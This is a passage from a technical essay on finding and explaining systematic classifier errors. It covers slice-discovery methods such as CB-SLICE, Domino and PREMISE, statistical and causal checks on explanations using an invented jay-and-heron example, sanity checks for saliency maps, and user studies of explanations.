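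CB-SLICE did best in nearly every case, but the comparison favours it in several ways. It groups only misclassified pictures. The reported accuracies imply that the Waterbirds model misclassified about 115 of 3,696 validation pictures, and that about 44% of these errors were in the two known slices. Those slices make up only 5% of the validation pictures, so a method that starts with every picture has far more pictures to sort through. The paper suggests that this partly explains CB-SLICE's lead.

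The scoring also matches each known slice with the group that fits it best, which favors methods that form more groups. CB-SLICE formed between 7 and 16 groups per dataset for these models, Domino between 2 and 6, and Spotlight 2 or 3. A fairer test would give every method the same number of groups and the same pictures.

The concept lists also included the causes of the errors. The researchers added four backgrounds to the bird concepts for Waterbirds, and a "red" concept to the digits for MNIST-Sum. When Abid and colleagues deleted the planted concept from their library, their method could give only hints of the cause. CB-SLICE reports no comparable test, although it acknowledges that its method may work less well with an incomplete list.

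CB-SLICE also requires the developer to use a bottleneck model instead of an ordinary network, and the two can differ in accuracy. On MetaShift, an ordinary network classified 76% of indoor dogs correctly, while the bottleneck models classified 48% and 42% correctly. On Waterbirds, accuracy on water birds over land was 75% for the ordinary network and 48% and 64% for the bottleneck models. Some of the errors CB-SLICE explains may therefore not occur in the network the developer wanted to understand.

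### Must an error begin with a wrong concept?

CB-SLICE assumes that "systematic errors must originate from these concept predictions", since the model predicts the class from them alone. Its own results include exceptions. In one MNIST-Sum group, the encoder recognised both digits as 2, but the label predictor gave their sum as 5 instead of 4. Both bottleneck models misclassified every validation picture of this pair. The training data included 25 pictures of it, compared with 250 of most other pairs.

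The label predictor was a single layer of weights, which is enough to add two digits. For digits i and j, it can give each possible sum n the score 2n(i + j) − n², which is highest for the correct sum. For two 2s, the sums 3, 4 and 5 score 15, 16 and 15. The layer could therefore have represented the right rule, but it did not learn it from so few examples of this pair. Changing the digit concepts would not really repair the error, because they were already correct.

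A missing concept can cause the same kind of failure. If the list includes wrinkled skin and large ears but nothing that distinguishes a hairless cat from an elephant, the two animals could have the same true concepts. The model would then have to give them the same answer, even if the encoder made no mistakes. The class label can also be wrong, as with the suspension bridge labelled "pier", even if every concept prediction is correct.

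The method remains useful without the premise, because it can narrow down where an error arose. Wrongly predicted keywords suggest that the error arose in the encoder. If the keywords are correct, the cause may be the label predictor, an incomplete concept list or incorrect labels.

The search also found groups that nobody had planted. In one, the encoder read a 3 on the right as a 2, so the model answered 5 instead of 6. In another, the encoder wrongly labeled land birds as medium-sized. About 94% of the birds with that label in the dataset are water birds, so the mistake makes the model more likely to answer "water bird". The model was right on about 80% of land birds over water, so the background alone does not explain these failures. The paper evaluates such groups only by inspecting examples. Every picture in them is an error, so they don't show how often the model is right on similar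 pictures.

### Word patterns in text errors

Text is easier to search because its words can serve as properties. PREMISE, an algorithm by Hedderich and colleagues, looks for combinations of words that are more common in errors than in correct answers, or the reverse. It chooses them by minimum description length, the principle that the best set of patterns gives the shortest complete description of the data.

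Suppose someone already knows which of 1,000 questions a classifier got wrong, and we want to tell them which questions contain a certain word. If k of n questions contain it, this takes

log₂ C(n, k) bits

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. For a word in 200 of the 1,000 questions, the cost is 717 bits. Now suppose the classifier got 500 questions wrong, and all 200 are among them. Describing the wrong and right answers separately costs only 481 bits, because there are fewer places to look. If the word occurs in 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the separate descriptions cost 713 bits.

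Listing a pattern also takes bits, so PREMISE keeps a pattern only if it saves more bits than listing it takes. A saving of 236 bits would easily justify listing the word, but a saving of 4 would not. This rule also keeps the list short, since a second pattern that covers the same questions saves few additional bits. PREMISE builds longer patterns from shorter ones and can treat related words, such as "color" and "colour", as alternatives. A significance test removes weak candidates before they join the list.

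Hedderich and colleagues applied PREMISE to two models that answer questions about pictures. Visual7W, which chooses among four answers, was right 54% of the time. PREMISE found 26 patterns linked to the model's correct answers and 29 linked to its errors, including "how many", "what color", "on top of" and "left to". A decision tree produced 4,309 patterns on the same data, too many to read.

The newer model, LXMERT, was about 70% accurate and also had trouble counting, but showed no error patterns for colour or position. Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, mention that other researchers had already identified the counting problem by hand, which makes it more credible than a pattern found by the search alone.

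The patterns for correct answers revealed two faults in the dataset that a search limited to errors would have missed. Visual7W did well on questions about who took a photograph because the answer was nearly always "photographer". It also did well on questions about the time on a clock, where the correct answer was usually a marker for an unknown word.

The model in the second study finds names of people, places and organisations. Its F1 score was 0.93 on the dataset it was trained for, but 0.61 on OntoNotes, which covers more topics. PREMISE found 190 patterns in about 16,000 sentences. Some involved brackets, which the two datasets encode differently, and others involved "Wall Street", which they label differently. Patterns with the words "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" pointed to Bible passages in which OntoNotes doesn't label any names. Many of the apparent errors therefore came from differences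 in how the datasets were prepared or labelled.

To test whether the patterns were useful, Hedderich and colleagues trained the model further on five training sentences for each of the top 50 patterns. Over 20 repetitions, this raised its F1 score to an average of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for random sentences. The gap is large compared with the standard errors of 0.003 and 0.005. The patterns evidently helped identify useful training examples, but part of the gain may come from the model learning OntoNotes' labelling conventions, including leaving names in the Bible unlabelled.

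### Groups that nobody planted

Most tests of slice discovery measure how well a program recovers a slice that the researchers already know. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks mainly cover whole-image classification and simple spurious correlations, as in Waterbirds and CelebA. It introduces a benchmark for models that locate objects in images, and a method that forms hypotheses about failing groups and checks them statistically. The method in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) asks a person whether selected examples belong to a suspected group, then uses the answers to choose which examples to ask about next. Its experiments are on detecting toxic text.

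Singh and colleagues looked for errors they had not introduced themselves in two networks that label every part of a street scene. They had no correct labels, so they used a second model to check each region that a network had marked as a person or a bicycle. If the second model found no such object, they counted the region as an error. They then compared the region with its nearest neighbours, using both the images and automatic captions. They report coherent groups of errors in both networks. However, the second model's own mistakes would also be counted as errors. If it often missed people in the dark, for example, those mistakes could form a false group.

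In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues measured how often descriptions of unplanted groups were accurate. Their program splits images into easy and hard ones by the model's confidence or performance on them. It clusters the two sets separately and pairs each hard cluster with the most similar easy one. It then picks three sentences from a prepared list to describe each hard cluster. One version picks the sentences closest to the hard cluster, while three others favour sentences that fit the hard cluster better than its paired easy one.

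A sentence passes if the model does clearly worse, on average, on all the images the sentence fits than it does overall. On NICO++, where the training data had planted links between objects and their surroundings, 24 to 50% of the sentences passed when the program searched each class separately. On ImageNet, with three ordinary pretrained networks, only 13 to 24% passed. The version that did not compare against easy images did best there.

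The difference may be partly due to small samples. On ImageNet, the program divided each class's 50 photographs into five easy and five hard clusters, so a cluster held five photographs on average. The prepared list may also have lacked the right sentence.

A sentence can describe a hard group correctly without explaining why the group is hard. On a set of driving scenes in bad conditions, the program often chose sentences about fog or rain. The sentences fit the pictures, but the model did not do much worse in fog or rain than it did overall, while it did do badly at night. The versions of the program that compared clusters did not identify this pattern because the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes, which made "taken at night" seem unimportant.

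These success rates come from the same images that the program used to choose the sentences, so new images would probably give lower rates. Csurka and colleagues don't report a test on new images, and neither does *CB-SLICE* for its unplanted groups. Domino's 36% comes from separate test data, but only for known slices, so it can't be used to estimate how often an unplanted group would be confirmed on new images.

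## How can one tell whether an explanation names the real cause?

Abid and colleagues could check whether their method correctly identified snow as the cause of a classifier's errors on dogs, because they had introduced the link between dogs and snow themselves. With well-distributed data, nobody has introduced a fault on purpose, so there is no known cause to compare an explanation with. The same errors may also fit several possible causes, such as the background, the distance to the animal, blur or a wrong label, because photographs with one unusual property often have others.

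A developer has to test an explanation on the classifier. The weakest evidence is that the same pattern of errors recurs on new pictures. The evidence is stronger if the pattern remains when the developer compares pictures that are alike in other respects, and stronger again if changing only the proposed property changes the classifier's answer. It is strongest if retraining the classifier to address that property removes the errors. But any of these results can occur even if the explanation is wrong.

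### A jay mistaken for a heron

When a network mistook a jay for a little blue heron, Yamauchi and colleagues' method explained the error with the phrase "wetland habitat". They note that most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, and take this to suggest that the network relied on a spurious correlation between background and class.

Their evidence comes from the network's embedding of the photograph. Moving the embedding slightly towards "wetland habitat" raised the heron score by 0.059 per unit of distance. Moving it towards "bird in motion" or "foraging behavior", the phrases from two earlier methods, lowered the score by about 0.01 per unit. This links "wetland habitat" to the heron score inside the network, but nobody changed the background in the photograph. The direction for "wetland habitat" may also represent other features that usually appear with wetlands in pictures,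 such as long legs or small, distant birds.

The list of candidate phrases is another reason for caution, because most of them describe features typical of the predicted class. A phrase about wetlands would probably be on the list for any picture that the network called a heron. Many jays are also blue, so colour could have contributed to the error.

Suppose a developer collects 200 new photographs of jays. The network misclassifies 12 of the 40 jays photographed in wetlands (30%) and 8 of the 160 photographed elsewhere (5%).

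### Does the pattern recur?

If the background had nothing to do with the errors, about 4 of the 20 would be in wetlands by chance, give or take 2. Twelve or more would occur about once in 30,000 samples. The new pictures therefore rule out luck, provided the developer suspected wetlands before looking at them.

Checking new pictures is worthwhile because a convincing group of errors may not reflect a real weakness. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people groups of pictures in which a model had failed to detect an object, and asked them to describe where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected up to 40 pictures that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. Whether a description was correct had no significant association with how many pictures in the original group fitted it.

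This procedure can also mislead. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank candidate pictures by similarity to the description, then checked the top ones by hand. The pictures that best match "a jay in a wetland" may show the bird unusually clearly, so the model could do well on them but badly on ordinary wetland pictures.

A more general problem is that new pictures usually come from the same kind of source as the old ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. If photographers rarely get close to birds in marshes, every new sample will show these birds mostly from far away, and the gap between 30% and 5% will recur whether the background or the distance causes the errors.

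One can also check whether an explanation predicts the classifier's specific wrong answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines circuits, small parts of a language model that supposedly account for its behaviour on a task. Most of the circuits tested reproduced the model's right answers much better than its specific wrong ones. If wetland backgrounds cause the errors on jays, the network should mistake the jays for herons or other wetland birds. If it calls most of them magpies, the background explains little. The network should also make more errors on herons photographed away from water.

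### How many explanations did the developer try?

The odds of one in 30,000 apply when a developer tests a single suspicion formed in advance. Abid and colleagues' library had 168 usable concepts. If none was related to the errors and a developer tested each at the 5% level, about 168 × 0.05 = 8.4 would appear significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶⁸, or 99.98%.

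One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/168, or about 0.0003. The wetland result would still pass, since its probability under chance is about 0.00003. But a real effect can fail the corrected test. If 8 of the errors had been in wetlands and 12 elsewhere, the error rates would have been 20% and 7.5%. Chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 2.5% of the time, so the result would pass at the 5% level but fail after correction.

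Another remedy is to search for explanations in one set of pictures and confirm them in another. On average, fewer than one of eight false findings would pass a second test at the 5% level. A developer who tests only the best explanation on the second set needs no correction for multiple tests, because that is a single test. The second set no longer protects against false findings if the developer keeps testing new explanations on it until one passes.

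These precautions guard against luck, but they can't reveal that distance is responsible for the wetland pattern.

### Comparing like with like

Suppose the developer now marks each jay as distant or close:

| Errors | Wetland | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Distant jays | 12 of 30 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Close jays | 0 of 10 | 0 of 140 |
| All jays | 12 of 40 (30%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |

The network misclassifies 40% of distant jays, both in wetlands and elsewhere, and no close ones. Distance therefore accounts for the entire gap in error rates between wetlands and other places. In wetlands, 75% of the jays are distant, so the overall error rate is 40% of 75%, or 30%. Elsewhere, 12.5% are distant, so the rate is 40% of 12.5%, or 5%.

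The two rates of 40% are uncertain because they come from only 50 birds. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is about −28 to +28 percentage points, so the background could still have a sizeable effect. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 185 distant jays from each setting.

Matching also works only for properties that the developer thinks to record. Distant birds may be blurred as well, in which case blur could be the real cause. Matching on more properties quickly leaves too few pictures to compare. Five yes-or-no properties have 32 combinations, so the 200 pictures would average about six per combination.

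A matched comparison can also hide an indirect cause. If water keeps photographers at a distance, wetlands lead to errors by making the birds small in the picture. Matching photographs on distance removes this effect from the comparison. The developer can reasonably say that jays are difficult to photograph in wetlands, but not that the network treats the background as a sign of a heron. A closer view would therefore help, but a different background would not.

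### Changing only the background

The developer could distinguish between the two explanations directly by cutting out jays that the network recognises in woods and pasting them into wetlands at the same size. If the network then classifies many of them as "little blue heron", it is responding to the background.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a score for how much a model relies on a suspected signal. They take inputs that lack the signal and that the model does not assign to the class linked with it, add the signal, and measure the share that the model then assigns to that class. In one experiment, the signal was a hospital tag pasted onto X-rays of hands. They treated a model as relying on a signal if more than 85% of inputs switched to the linked class, and as sound if fewer than 10%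 did for every signal tested.

It is easy to add a tag to an X-ray without disturbing the rest of the image, but harder to add a wetland to a photograph of a jay. Pasting leaves cut edges and mismatched light, which may themselves confuse the network. The developer should therefore also paste each jay into a different wood. If the network newly misclassifies 11 of 100 jays when they are moved to a wetland and 9 when they are moved to a different wood, editing causes most of the new errors.

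Testing an edit only on misclassified pictures can also be misleading, because many of them lie close to the boundary between two classes and almost any edit will correct some of them. The developer needs to try the same edit on pictures that the network classified correctly, and to compare it with an edit that should make no difference.

Even a clear result shows only that the network responds to wetlands, not that this response caused the original errors. A network could be slightly sensitive to the background and still make all 20 errors because the birds are distant. To find out what caused the errors, the developer would have to change the background behind the misclassified jays and count how many errors disappear, then do the same with the birds' size.

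### Retraining without the suspected cause

Retraining tests whether the suspected property of the training data leads to the errors. For example, one could add 100 pictures of jays in wetlands to the training data and retrain the network. If these pictures resemble the earlier ones, about 75 of the jays will be distant, so the errors could fall because the network has learned to recognise small jays, even if it never used the background.

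A better design is to train three separate networks. One receives 100 extra pictures of close jays in wetlands, another receives 100 of distant jays elsewhere, and a control receives 100 ordinary pictures of jays. The close wetland jays should reduce the errors most if the background is the cause, and the distant jays should if distance is the cause. The developer should train each version several times, because a difference of two or three errors can arise from the random starting weights.

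The control matters because extra data often help for unrelated reasons. Bell and Sagun's extra face photographs, for example, could have narrowed the gaps between groups whether the original cause was neglect, variety or an unrecorded attribute. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a teacher looks at altered images and decides which to add to the training data. The control is a "random teacher" that accepts or rejects each image with equal probability. If the random teacher improves the network as much as the real one, the gain comes from having more images, not from the teacher's judgement.

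If the errors persist after retraining, the background may still be the cause. The data may still contain a weak link between wetlands and herons, and networks can rely on a weak cue if it is easy to detect. The developer can check this by repeating the background swap on the retrained network. If the network no longer responds to wetlands but still misclassifies the same jays, the background was probably not the main cause.

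### Would another method have named something else?

All these tests start from an explanation, and a different set of example pictures, known as a probe dataset, might have produced a different one. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They explained it using two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, in which people had labelled the objects. The leading concepts for a hockey arena included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal.

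Other methods also gave different results for the two collections. One method assigns a concept to each unit of the network, and 60 of 123 units received very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers also compared the concept activation vectors from the two collections for 32 concepts. Both vectors for a concept usually recognised it well, but their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, meaning they were nearly at right angles. Many directions can separate the same pictures, so high accuracy does not show that a vector is the direction the network uses.

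Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. The researchers recommend a probe dataset similar to the training data. For the jay, a developer could repeat the explanation with a second set of wetland pictures and discard the explanation if the answer changes.

They also question whether networks build their answers from the concepts in the explanations. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network first detects the toilet, which is implausible if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. They measured how well concepts and scenes could be recognised, using average precision adjusted for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were used to explain. For a set of bird pictures, it was 2.3%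 for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. All five main concepts for "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

The comparison somewhat favours the scene classes, because the whole scene network was trained on them, while only a linear model on top of a ready-made encoder was trained on the concepts. A network might also use a rough version of a concept that is too unreliable for labelling pictures. Still, concepts that are hard to learn are poor evidence of how a network reached its answer, and Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend leaving them out. They also suggest generating pictures with and without a concept to see whether the network's answer changes.

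### Does the explanation depend on the network at all?

Some heat maps fail an even more basic requirement, that they depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and checking whether the heat maps changed. They also checked whether the heat maps changed when a network was trained on shuffled labels, which leave no real relationship between picture and class to learn.

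Maps based on gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the score, changed when the weights were random, and so did maps from GradCAM. Guided BackProp, which ignores negative effects as it traces the score back to the pixels, produced almost the same maps with random weights, as did its combination with GradCAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. They can look convincing because a bird classifier could plausibly use a bird's outline.

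*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that sanity checks can mislead because their results depend on the task. Guided BackProp passed on specially made pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two further problems with the sanity checks. Maps of random noise score extremely well because no two of them are alike. Also, randomizing the weights in the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact, so an accurate map should stay partly the same. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the picture to see which ones affected the network's answer, Guided BackProp did better than several gradient-based methods that score well in the sanity checks.

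The checks are therefore useful for warning of a problem, but not for ranking methods. A developer could apply one to the jay example by running the whole procedure on an untrained network. If the procedure still produced "wetland habitat", the phrase would probably come from the list of candidates or from CLIP, and the developer would learn little from it about the trained network.

### Do explanations help people find faults?

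An accurate explanation is of little use to a developer who misunderstands it. In a 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The classifier either was sound or relied on a spurious signal. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

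| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept explanations rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanation methods are ineffective when the user doesn't know the fault in advance. But even without a warning, people shown heat maps or concept explanations gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one, so the explanations raised some doubt.

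Their tests without participants give stronger reasons for concern. Heat maps often highlighted the spurious signal even for models that did not rely on it. When the concept list left out the signal, concept scores did not differ significantly between models that relied on it and models that did not. Concept explanations also had trouble detecting a blurred background even when blur was on the list. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods may detect unknown spurious correlations.

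More recent studies show how hard explanations are to use even under favourable conditions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated classifier would label curves. The classifier based each label on a peak or a valley, and a heat map highlighted a region that overlapped the one the classifier used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves, then predicted the labels of another 20 without being told the answers.

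Average accuracy was 69% with fully correct heat maps, 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell significantly when overlap dropped from 100% to 70%, from 100% to 55% and from 85% to 70%. Baer and colleagues did not correct for five comparisons because they held that each addressed a separate question, but all three differences would also be significant at a corrected threshold of 1%.

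Only 14 of the 51 people who saw fully correct heat maps could name the rule afterwards. Of the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, 11 described the wrong pattern or none. With 55% overlap, participants' accuracy was close to guessing, yet 37% said they understood how the classifier worked. Unfamiliar curves are harder to interpret than photographs of birds, so the results may be too pessimistic for image classifiers. But people can guess a plausible cause from a photograph without using the explanation, which makes it harder to tell whether the explanation helped.

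*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people predicted a classifier's decisions less well with uninformative explanations than with none. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), people used similar examples to judge whether a classifier's answers were right, which is easier than finding out why an answer is wrong. Choosing the examples by their important features, rather than by ordinary nearest neighbours, raised the share of correct judgements slightly, from 65% to 70%.

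Developers may do better when they know what to look for. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked participants to mark spurious concepts in two models so that the researchers could remove them. The instructions described a wolf classifier that relied on snow, and the researchers had added some potentially spurious concepts to one model's concept list. This is a reasonable way to test a repair tool, but the participants were more like the group that Adebayo and colleagues warned than like developers searching for an unknown fault.

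The length of the explanation also matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to identify concepts in pictures and use them to predict a classifier's answer. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8 entries, 61% with 16 and 57% with 32. Their predictions were right about 64% of the time with any of these lists, and 60% with example pictures instead of concepts. Most preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The suggested limit of 32 therefore reflects preference as much as performance. It applies to the concepts people have to read, so a method can search 168 concepts if it reports only three.

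### Useful before it is proved

Defenders of these methods can reply that even an incorrect explanation can be useful, because it can suggest what to test next. A study by Johnson and colleagues provides some support. Participants who saw groups found by Domino or a similar program formed more correct hypotheses than those who saw a random sample of errors. Different people often drew different conclusions from the same group, which is a problem if they accept those conclusions without testing them, but it also gives them more hypotheses to test.

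In the invented jay example, the developer might discover the real cause by following a wrong explanation. The phrase "wetland habitat" would lead the developer to sort the photographs by background. After seeing the gap between 30% and 5%, the developer would then look more closely at the wetland pictures, where most of the birds are distant. A developer who stopped at "wetland habitat" could instead spend months collecting pictures of close jays in marshes. Johnson and colleagues warn that acting on an incorrect hypothesis can even make a model worse for other groups.

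*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that, at its best, interpretation can identify the root cause of a model's faults and guide repairs. It cites a concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays whose performance improved significantly when medical experts corrected its concept predictions. It notes that such concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets.

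*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by the decisions it improves, which for debugging means by how well the repaired model performs on test data. This standard is sensible for a developer, but a false explanation can meet it. If "wetland habitat" led the developer to add 100 ordinary pictures of jays in wetlands, about 75 would show distant birds. The errors would probably fall, so the explanation would score well even though the background had not caused them.
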